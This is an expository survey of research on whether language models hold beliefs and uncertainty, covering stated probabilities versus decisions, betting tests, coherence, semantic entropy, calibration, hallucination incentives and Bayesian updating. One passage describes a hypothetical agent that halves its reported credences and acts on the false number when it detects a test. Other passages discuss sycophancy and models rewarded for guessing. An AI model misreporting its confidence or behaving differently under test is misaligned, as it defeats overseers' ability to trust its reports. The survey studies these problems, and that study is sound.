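Suppose ruling out the disease has a value of 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. At a low stated risk, an agent rules the disease out in 70% of cases and defers in 30%, for an average of 0.15. At a higher stated risk, it rules the disease out in 20%, defers in 60% and diagnoses in 20%, for an average of 0.5, so its choices have moved toward diagnosis, as they should. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and checked whether any set of values made the average rise from each group to the next.

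In 9 of the 16 pairings, the average rose clearly at every step where the choices changed. In six, the results were consistent with an average that never fell, but did not clearly show that it always rose. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. The test is lenient because it allows any preferences. A model that diagnosed illness less often as the risk it stated increased could still pass, since its choices would fit a preference for wrong diagnoses.

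Yamin and colleagues also tried putting a proper scoring rule in the prompt, an idea from Hullman's seminar. When they told GPT-5 or DeepSeek that squared error would determine its score, its probabilities changed about as much as when they asked the same question again. Probabilities from Llama, the weakest model, typically changed by 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 on repetition. This larger change does not show that the new probabilities matched Llama's beliefs any better.

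### The costs behind the choices

In their revealed-preference study from May 2026, Yamin and colleagues inferred losses, or how bad each outcome is, from choices for the same tasks and models, with deferral as a third option. If a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless diagnosis, diagnosing is better than ruling the disease out at a 20% risk, but deferring is better still if it is less than 0.8 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. The researchers assumed that a model is more likely to choose an action with a lower expected loss, then found the losses that made the model's choices most probable.

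The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, they copied the model's own probability from another conversation into the decision prompt and inferred the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from choices | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
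|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The inferred penalties for errors have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, the models' descriptions of their own priorities were poor. They often gave missed disease more weight, relative to needless diagnosis, than the models' choices implied.

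The last column is more directly relevant to belief. When the text included GPT-5's own probability, every decision it made at high reasoning fitted that probability and a single set of costs. Without the probability in the text, about a quarter of its decisions did not fit. The stated probability can therefore determine the model's decisions when it is in the text, but otherwise the model does not reliably act as if it had worked out the same probability.

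Adding a probability also made the models more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had increased. This makes it harder to separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities, they predicted the benefit assuming that only the model's beliefs would change. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit, compared with 0.75 when they allowed the penalties to change too. Experiments on people have a similar problem, because stating a belief can change what someone does next. Yamin and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by using separate conversations, but that wouldn't work with a person, who remembers what she has just said.

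Telling a model which costs to use usually shifted its choices in the direction those costs implied, but often by too little or too much. Even for GPT-5 at high reasoning, the choices moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

### Betting against one's own forecast

If a market gives an event a 45% chance and a bettor gives it 70%, she should bet that it will happen, however much she chooses to risk. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet this way. They collected each model's probabilities for 366 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave the model the market's probability and up to $100 to bet.

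In every version of the test, each model took the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The bets were not random, though, since a model usually chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising the expected logarithm of money, which rewards caution.

To check whether the models were simply bad at betting, Pal and colleagues asked them to bet on a fair coin at a market probability of 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time, and only Google's smaller Gemma model chose the wrong side. Learning from the market price is not a sufficient explanation for the models' bets either. A bettor who starts at 70% and moves partway towards a market price of 45% still ends up above it, so she should bet less but not switch sides.

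The researchers' example prompt for the real questions includes a worked bet on "Yes", whereas the coin prompt includes one on each side. This could have nudged models towards "Yes" on the real questions, and the coin test would not detect it. The prompt also told the model to form a new estimate before betting. If that estimate differed from the earlier one, the bet could fit the new estimate perfectly, and the inconsistency would be between two forecasts instead of between a forecast and an action.

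The same paper reports that when a user challenged an answer, models generally defended it more often if they had been more confident in it, though this varied widely across models and subjects. Models also revised their probabilities poorly when they received new evidence about patients. Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet better, and by one measure they bet against their own forecasts more often. That last result is weak because it comes from only seven models, but it is a reason not to treat a good calibration score as evidence of what a model will do.

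### Probabilities that do not fit together

A set of probabilities can also be inconsistent before anyone acts on it. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a probability of 0.3 and is about to order a blood test. She gives a positive result a probability of 0.4, and would then raise her credence in the disease to 0.6. After a negative result, which has a probability of 0.6, she would lower it to 0.1. The average of the credences she expects to have is

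0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3,

which matches her present credence. If she had said 0.2 before the test, she would have been expecting, on average, to change her mind upwards, and should have done so already. Statisticians call this rule the law of iterated expectation.

Yamin and colleagues tested the rule by withholding one of a patient's characteristics. They asked the models for the probability of disease without it, the probability of each possible value, and the probability of disease given each value. The models generally broke the rule by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A stated probability can explain a decision even if it conflicts with other beliefs. For example, a doctor may say 0.2 when her other beliefs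 imply 0.3, and still act on 0.2.

People break the laws of probability too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is a conjunction error, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, so the belief researchers find depends partly on how they word the question.

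Decisions vary with wording as well. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Researchers call such changes framing effects.

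*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) compares people and models on a more systematic measure of incoherence. The probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold. When people judge each of these separately, the first two tend to add up to more than the third. Across eight such identities, people's average error is close to zero when the identity adds as many judgements as it subtracts, clearly positive when it adds one more than it subtracts, and about twice as large when it adds two more.

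One explanation is that people mentally sample cases, then pull each answer towards 50% because the sample is small. If someone draws *N* samples for an event whose underlying probability is θ, this theory gives an average answer of

(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where β is the strength of the pull. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.6 for either become answers of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58. The two parts now add up to 0.68, an excess of 0.10, even though the underlying probabilities are perfectly coherent. A rival theory attributes the errors to noise in reading the samples and predicts the same pattern.

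Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 when they asked about 24 pairs of weather and political events. The models' repeated answers varied most for probabilities near 50%, as people's do. Larger models made smaller errors, but none gave fully coherent probabilities. All four models are now old, so the sizes of their errors are weak evidence about current systems. The similarity still supports the speaker's argument in Hullman's dialogue, since the same failings would count against many people's beliefs.

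### One number behind sixteen answers

If every answer is a noisy report, researchers should look for what many answers have in common instead of relying on one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took this approach with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

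For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 specified when to act, using four decision thresholds from 5% to 33.3% and three ways of describing each. For example, a 10% threshold could be described as an instruction to screen at a 10% risk, an instruction to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as needless screening, or a bet that wins nine points or loses one.

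Smolin and Wilder then inferred one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They required the chance of acting to rise with *z* according to

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(*z*),

where β is positive and logit means the logarithm of the odds. With α = 6.6 and β = 3, a model would act about 10% of the time at *z* = 0.05, half the time at 0.1 and 92% of the time at 0.2. After fitting α and β on some cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted all 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

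For highly capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Predictions for these models remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equations without one of the three kinds of description, or without one of the domains. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, using only the stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the researchers got from using all the other answers together.

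Weaker models were much less predictable. They also showed framing effects, often requiring a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about costs. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can still have degrees of belief, because their answers to different prompts rise and fall together, but do not reliably convert those beliefs into probabilities or thresholds. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a related gap between models that were repeatedly asked a question whose answer should not vary. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models trained further on a narrow task often did.

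These results are the best behavioural evidence so far that a stated probability can explain what a language model does. They matter most to interpretationists, who attribute beliefs when doing so predicts behaviour well. They also appear to conflict with Pal's betting results, but the models tested are a generation apart. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether answers rise and fall together, which can be true even if a model consistently bets on the wrong side of its stated probability.

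One number might predict many answers even if they don't all come from the same belief. Two doctors who have never met would both give a frail 80-year-old a higher probability of disease than a healthy 20-year-old, and both would screen the older patient more readily. We could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's probabilities, even though the two don't come from a shared belief the way one person's words and actions do.

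Smolin and Wilder's last experiment helps distinguish these possibilities. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different pieces of reasoning about each case, without requiring a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Across 30 cases in each domain, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, reasoning that focused on a patient's age could lead to consistently higher probabilities than reasoning that focused on his normal blood pressure.

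In a further run with all 16 prompts, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces. So part of the hidden number reflects the model's general response to the evidence, as with the two doctors, and part is specific to the instance that has just done the reasoning. The model may therefore have no single belief about a patient until it has reasoned about the case.

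### Passing without believing, and passing while lying

A hospital spreadsheet could pass all of these tests if it calculated a patient's risk correctly, displayed the result and printed "treat" whenever the risk exceeded 10%. Its action would give no information beyond the displayed number, its choices would follow the risk, and its probabilities would be coherent. Yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can explain why not, since we can predict its output from its formulas at least as well as by attributing beliefs to it. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of inner representation, would say that the spreadsheet lacks it. Smolin and Wilder concede that a person with this view could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

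The tests also miss some kinds of lie. Imagine an agent that always reports half its real credence. It treats patients when its real credence is above 10%, so its choices still follow the reported risk, with a threshold of 5%. We can recover the real credence by doubling the reported one, so the report loses no information and passes the sufficiency test. If the agent honestly reports how likely each blood result is, its halved credences also obey the law of iterated expectation, since 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

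This agent's actual threshold for treatment is 10%, because it considers a missed disease 9 times as bad as a needless treatment. To an observer, it looks like an honest agent with a threshold of 5% and a ratio of 19. Comparing its reports with patients' outcomes would show that the reports were too low, but an honest agent that underestimated risk would make the same error.

Smolin and Wilder's prompts could expose this deceptive agent. If told to screen patients whose risk is at least 10%, it would screen some for whom it had stated a risk of only 6%. But a more careful agent could also act on the false number, at least when it detected signs of a test. Its stated probabilities and actions would then agree, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule it out.

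## Uncertainty as a number, a word and a state of mind

When researchers call a model uncertain, they may be measuring the probability it states, how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, how much its repeated answers differ in meaning, or how far several separately trained models disagree. On the same question, one of these measures can be high while another is zero.

### Sure of the answer, split between two wordings

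Suppose someone asks a language model which organ makes insulin. The model has a probability of 0.5 of writing "The pancreas" and 0.5 of writing "Insulin comes from the pancreas". Engineers often measure the spread of such probabilities by entropy. For a question *x* with possible answers *y*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives it as

−Σ P(*y* | *x*) ln P(*y* | *x*).

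The entropy here is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69, the same as for a fair coin toss. It would be zero if the model always wrote the same words. By this measure the model is quite uncertain, although it names the pancreas every time.

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. A program collects several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Both sentences about the pancreas fall into one group with a probability of 1, so their semantic entropy is zero. One version needs only the answers, so it works on models whose probabilities a company keeps private.

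In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These answers differ in meaning, and if they were equally likely, the semantic entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers like these as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the matter. But a model that has learned a common medical mistake may repeat it every time, so a semantic entropy of zero doesn't mean that an answer is right.

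Engineers can also train several networks on the same task, starting each from different random weights, and compare their outputs. If five networks all name the pancreas, their answers match on the organ even if the wording differs. The answers might still all be wrong, since the networks learned from the same text.

If someone then asks the first model how sure it is, it might write "80%", even though it never names another organ. Nobody can read a person's degree of belief directly, so the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it with bets, and the statistician Leonard Savage added that a well-designed bet works like a proper scoring rule. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) argues that machines, unlike people, need no such device because they simply output the probabilities they compute. That is true of the probabilities a language model gives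 to tokens, but the "80%" is an elicited probability, which need not agree with them.

### A fair coin and an unexamined coin

According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a learner is uncertain because it has to generalise from a limited set of examples, its assumptions may be wrong, and its data may contain noise or errors. Engineers usually call uncertainty aleatoric when it is due to chance in the world and epistemic when it is due to the learner's lack of knowledge.

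Imagine a woman who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair. She gives heads a probability of 0.5. A friend then hands her a trick coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, without saying which. If she considers the two equally likely, her probability of heads is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

She gives both coins the same probability of heads, but only the trick coin's result will change her probability for its next toss. If it lands heads, she becomes 90% confident that it favours heads, and her probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the fair coin, it stays at 0.5.

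To record this difference before the toss, she needs a probability for each possible bias of the coin, which statisticians call a second-order distribution. The software package in *probly* (2026) can split the uncertainty in such a distribution into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It can also take the distribution's mean to get an ordinary probability, but this discards the information about which kind of uncertainty is present.

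One way to calculate the split is with entropy. The trick coin's total uncertainty is 0.693, the entropy of a 50% chance. If the woman learned which way the coin was biased, 0.325 would remain, because even a coin that lands heads 90% of the time sometimes lands tails. This remainder is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.368 is epistemic. For the fair coin, all 0.693 is aleatoric.

Disagreement between trained networks is a rough measure of the epistemic part of uncertainty. If half the networks put a patient's chance of disease at 90% and the rest put it at 10%, the average is 50%, but the networks have learned different things and more data might resolve the disagreement. If every network's estimate is 50%, more data of the same kind probably won't help.

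What counts as chance also depends on what the learner can find out. A doctor who has only felt a swollen wrist may have no better estimate than a 50% chance of a fracture, whereas an X-ray could move her estimate close to 0 or 100%. The woman who made the drink knew whether it was tea or coffee, but a language model can't tell from the sentence about the kettle.

### The feeling of being sure

People rarely calculate an entropy before they hesitate. When asked for the capital of Australia, someone may answer "Canberra" and feel sure, or answer "Sydney" with a doubt she can't explain. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* (2024) argues that these feelings vary in ways that people's probability estimates do not. For instance, a man might think there is a 70% chance that his quiz answer is right and the same chance that he will be happy in a house he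 is about to buy, yet feel far more uncertain about the house.

Psychologists test whether confidence tracks accuracy by asking people to rate how sure they are after each answer. Suppose Anna and Ben each get seven out of ten questions right. Anna rates every answer 70%, while Ben rates his seven right answers 99% and his three wrong ones 90%. Anna is calibrated, and Ben, whose ratings average 96%, is overconfident by 26 percentage points. But a listener could use Ben's ratings to decide which answers to check, which is impossible with Anna's because they are all the same. Psychologists therefore measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from calibration. One way is to take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one got the higher rating. Ben scores 100%, and Anna scores 50%, the level of chance, if each tie counts as half.

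People's confidence is informative but biased. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, though random error in the ratings can produce part of that pattern. When they give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range is usually too narrow. Answers that come to mind easily feel right whether or not they are. But people who can't recall an answer can often predict better than chance whether they would recognise it in a list.

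Engineers apply the same two tests to language models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words as signals of confidence in 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion weights. The hedging words were the best signal overall. Models did better on reasoning tasks than on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, and accurate models were not always reliable in their confidence. Good calibration did not guarantee that a model ranked right answers above wrong ones, so a model can resemble either Anna or Ben.

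Stated numbers can be poor by either test. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models' stated confidence on medical exam questions was above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions. But a person's confidence rating usually draws on a feeling that comes with the answer, while a model's stated number need not draw on anything comparable.

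### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why models invent answers instead of writing "I don't know". They start with a model before post-training and assume that everything in its training text is true. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in that text. Documents about people often give a date of birth, and no pattern links this person's name to any date, so a model that predicts text well should spread its probability over all 365 dates. When a program picks one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but log loss would penalise it for predicting documents badly.

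To make the argument general, Kalai and colleagues connect writing answers to judging them. They imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The model sorts the mixture by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain cut-off. Its rate of errors when writing must then satisfy

error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ.

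In this formula, *m* is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. For an unknown birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. If the model sorts birthdays no better than chance, *m* is 0.5 and the error rate is at least 1 − 0.005 − δ. Training with log loss pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. A calibrated model that can't recognise true birthdays will therefore write false ones almost every time.

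To estimate how many facts are like this, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday because it appears many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work published in *Nature*, contrasts one-off details with regularities such as grammar, which recur so often that they do not make errors unavoidable.

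Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, but its grading guide might still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained made-up information.

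They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the target is 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − 9(1 − *p*)

points for answering. That is positive only when *p* is above 0.9, so it should otherwise abstain. At a target of 75%, a mistake costs three points. Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

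The part of the argument about arbitrary facts is a proof, but it doesn't show that language models must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that models can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which would make no errors if it wrote "I don't know" in response to everything else. Such a program would be badly calibrated as a text predictor, though. GPT-4 showed something like this trade-off on multiple-choice questions, where its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards.

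The argument about tests is plausible but harder to prove. A test changes a model only if developers train the model to do well on it or use its scores to choose between versions, and counting how tests are graded doesn't show how much overconfidence the grading causes. Models also make confident errors that aren't guesses about obscure facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It receives the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells words out in its reasoning, counts letters reliably. Penalizing mistakes helps with such an error only if something in the model distinguishes the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

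Kalai and colleagues note that students bluff in exams for the same reason. But students also learn outside exams that it is embarrassing to make up a friend's birthday.

### What "likely" means to a person and to a model

Most people express uncertainty in words. Readers of an intelligence report could easily interpret a phrase such as "almost certain" in different ways, so Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, studied in the mid-twentieth century what numbers readers attach to such phrases. People do not use these phrases as if each had an exact threshold, but van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, found that a theory with exact thresholds can explain their choice of words, provided it also allows for limited attention and speakers' goals.

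Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, later published in *npj Complexity*, compared how people and models interpret 17 such phrases. They put each phrase into short scenarios and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4 what probability the phrase conveyed. The human figures came from an earlier survey of 123 people recruited through social media.

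GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the phrases and GPT-4's on 12. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, a news article from the researchers' institute, gives 13 for the published version. The median answers of GPT-4 and people differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". According to Ballon, people gave "likely" a probability of about two thirds and GPT-4 gave it about four fifths. The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5's answers were generally closer to people's than GPT-4's were, and Llama 2's were often further away.

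When a story was about a man or a woman, the GPT models' answers varied less, and sometimes a model gave the same number in every scenario. The 2024 results show this with either pronoun and almost no difference between the two, although *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes it as an effect of changing "he" to "she". Language had a larger effect than gender. Between English and Chinese, the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. Translation may be the reason, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

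Kejriwal suggests that people rely on context and experience, while models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text. The study did not test this explanation. The human answers came from a separate survey that did not use the researchers' scenarios, so the scenarios could account for some of the gap. The study also collected only about 15 answers per phrase from each model, so it could have missed smaller differences.

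The direction of an error depends on who is writing. If a doctor writes that recovery is "likely", meaning 65%, a model that reads the word as 80% may overstate the patient's chances. If the model uses the word for its own 80% estimate, a patient who takes it to mean 65% will be too pessimistic. The second case assumes that a model uses a word the same way when writing as when reading. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested that assumption on 19 newer models by converting words to numbers and back. Most were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. The study also compared 11 phrases with human answers pooled from 20 earlier surveys. When the researchers asked for explanations as well as numbers, each model's answers varied less, but the models differed more from one another.

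Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 data and asked it to choose a phrase to describe a probability. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose whether another specimen would "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" be below 99. Its choices were better than random on all four measures of consistency, but well short of perfect on most. On one measure it scored well by choosing the same phrase even when the probability changed. Readers can learn very little from a phrase used that way, even if its dictionary meaning matches the human one.

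These results are compatible with the finding that hedging words are the best guide to a model's errors. The words can rank answers well, so that those marked "probably" are right more often than those marked "perhaps", even if readers take the words to mean the wrong percentages.

### When a system is uncertain itself

A weather database can record that forecasters disagree about tomorrow's weather without being uncertain itself. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, the philosopher Luis Rosa (2026) asks what else a system would need to be uncertain. Rosa leaves consciousness aside and looks for an attitude of uncertainty that has a particular function inside a system and in its behaviour.

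For people, the attitude can come apart from the evidence. Someone may be certain that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet although her evidence leaves it open, and someone else may doubt that he could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he could. Rosa finds the same gap in machines. Suppose people sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic, and disagree about those that contain "Thanks a lot". A network that learns from their labels may classify such a review as sincere without hesitation. The uncertainty is in its data, and the network has jumped to a conclusion. (Rosa calls uncertainty in the evidence "epistemic", whereas engineers use that word for what the learner lacks.)

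He also argues that uncertainty need not involve probability. Maria, a young student, knows that there are eight planets but has never heard of Jupiter or any of the others. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she understands the question and is uncertain of the answer, but she can't give a credence to "Jupiter is the largest planet" because she has no concept of Jupiter. She also doesn't need to have a belief about her own ignorance, since small children and animals can be uncertain without thinking about their own minds. Her uncertainty is an attitude towards a question, and a program could have something similar if it stored "Does this patient have the disease?" as an open question after failing to derive an answer, even if it had no way of handling probabilities.

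The hardest cases for Rosa are systems in which a part seems uncertain but the whole does not. Suppose a network gives a claim a probability of 0.85, and a larger program treats anything above 0.8 as true. The program then draws further conclusions from the claim and acts on it without hesitation. Rosa prefers to say that this system isn't uncertain at all, because the 0.85 never does what uncertainty does, such as making the system hesitate. The alternative is to say that the system is uncertain and ignores its own uncertainty, which would explain why it seems defective. But Rosa points out that when people complain that machines should be less sure of themselves, they want the machines to behave differently, and an unused number inside would not satisfy them.

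His answer needs care when the action is a sensible gamble. The doctor who treats at a 15% probability of disease acts firmly but is still uncertain. She also uses the 15% in other decisions, by ordering a test, warning the patient and changing course if the result is negative. Rosa's program has discarded the 0.85, since it also reasons from the claim as though it were settled. A system can therefore cross a threshold for action and still be uncertain, provided the probability goes on affecting what it does next.

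DeepSeek's three birthday answers look much like Rosa's program. Each reply gave a single date with no sign of doubt, despite the instruction to answer only if the model knew. If the model's probabilities were spread over many dates, picking one token hid that spread from the reader, who could see it only by asking again. On Rosa's account, the high semantic entropy across the three conversations doesn't mean that the model was uncertain in any one of them. A system would have a much better claim to being uncertain if it detected the spread and then looked up the date or wrote that it didn't know.

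## Learning and changing one's mind

A system that doubts a birthday and looks it up still has to revise its answer to fit what it finds. Researchers usually judge such revisions, in people and in machines, by Bayes' rule. The tenant who heard her boiler knock was following this rule when she raised her probability for the old boiler from 0.5 to 0.82. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, it is

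P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*E*).

P(*H*) is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrives. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The result, P(*H* | *E*), is the posterior. The rule doesn't determine the prior, so two people can follow it, see the same evidence and still disagree.

### Where a new fact goes

Suppose a woman reads a new sign saying that her pharmacy now closes at five instead of six. Connections between cells in her brain change, and the memory may last for years or fade within a week. She will probably change her plans too, and set off at half past four. If she remembers where she got the information and later learns that the sign was a prank, she can go back to believing that the pharmacy closes at six.

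A developer could give a language model the new hours by training it on documents that mention them. This changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation until somebody changes the weights again. The training program reduces the log loss on the documents, rather than holding probabilities for "five" and "six" and revising them by Bayes' rule. Since the same weights contribute to answers on other subjects, those answers can change too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about false facts and had to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without them the models brought up the false facts in reply to unrelated questions.

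A customer could also tell a chatbot about the new hours, and the chatbot could then use them in its answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. As with the user's penicillin allergy, the information affects only that conversation and does not change the model's weights. The model can use it only while the sentence remains in the text it is processing, so it will still tell the next customer "six". People do not separate what they learn for one conversation from what they learn permanently in this way.

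### How people depart from the rule

In an experiment from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically estimate 70% to 80%. Psychologists call this conservatism, because people revise in the right direction but not far enough.

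People can also revise their beliefs too far by neglecting the base rate, which is how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9/98, or about 9%, chance of being ill. Many people, including doctors, give an answer much closer to 90%.

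Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence depends on the task. Laboratory experiments generally find underreaction, while surveys of economic forecasts often find overreaction. People can even make both errors with the same signals, underreacting when they infer something's current state and overreacting when they forecast what it will do next.

In motivated reasoning, the weight people give to evidence depends on what they would like to be true. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side. Each group thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted, and each became more convinced of its original view. This doesn't prove that their wishes were responsible, because someone with good grounds for a view has some reason to be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. A participant's change of belief may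 follow Bayes' rule given their own assumptions about how reliable a source is, even if it breaks the rule given the experimenter's assumptions.

A language model could favour welcome conclusions without wanting anything. If developers reward replies that users like, the model may learn to agree with whatever a user suggests, a tendency called sycophancy. A user's opinion may be some evidence about a question, so changing an answer in response is a fault only when the change is larger than the evidence justifies. *BASIL* (2025) therefore uses Bayesian updating to assess sycophancy.

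### Bayesian inference without a Bayesian program

If a user types "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:", a language model will probably continue with "Lima", although nobody has told it to name capitals. In 2022 Xie and colleagues proposed that learning from examples in a prompt is implicit Bayesian inference. On this theory, the model acts as though it uses the examples to weigh up possible tasks, much as the tenant weighed up two boilers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a growing body of work that interprets language models in this way. The theory is plausible because a network that predicts many kinds of document needs to work out which kind it has been given, and small networks have learned to track such probabilities in artificial sources.

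One test of whether language models learn as a Bayesian would uses a consequence of Bayes' rule. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions should not drift, on average, as she generates further examples from her own predictions. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The doctor's credences before and after her blood test also had this property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used it to build a set of checks, and language models failed them in experiments with artificial data.

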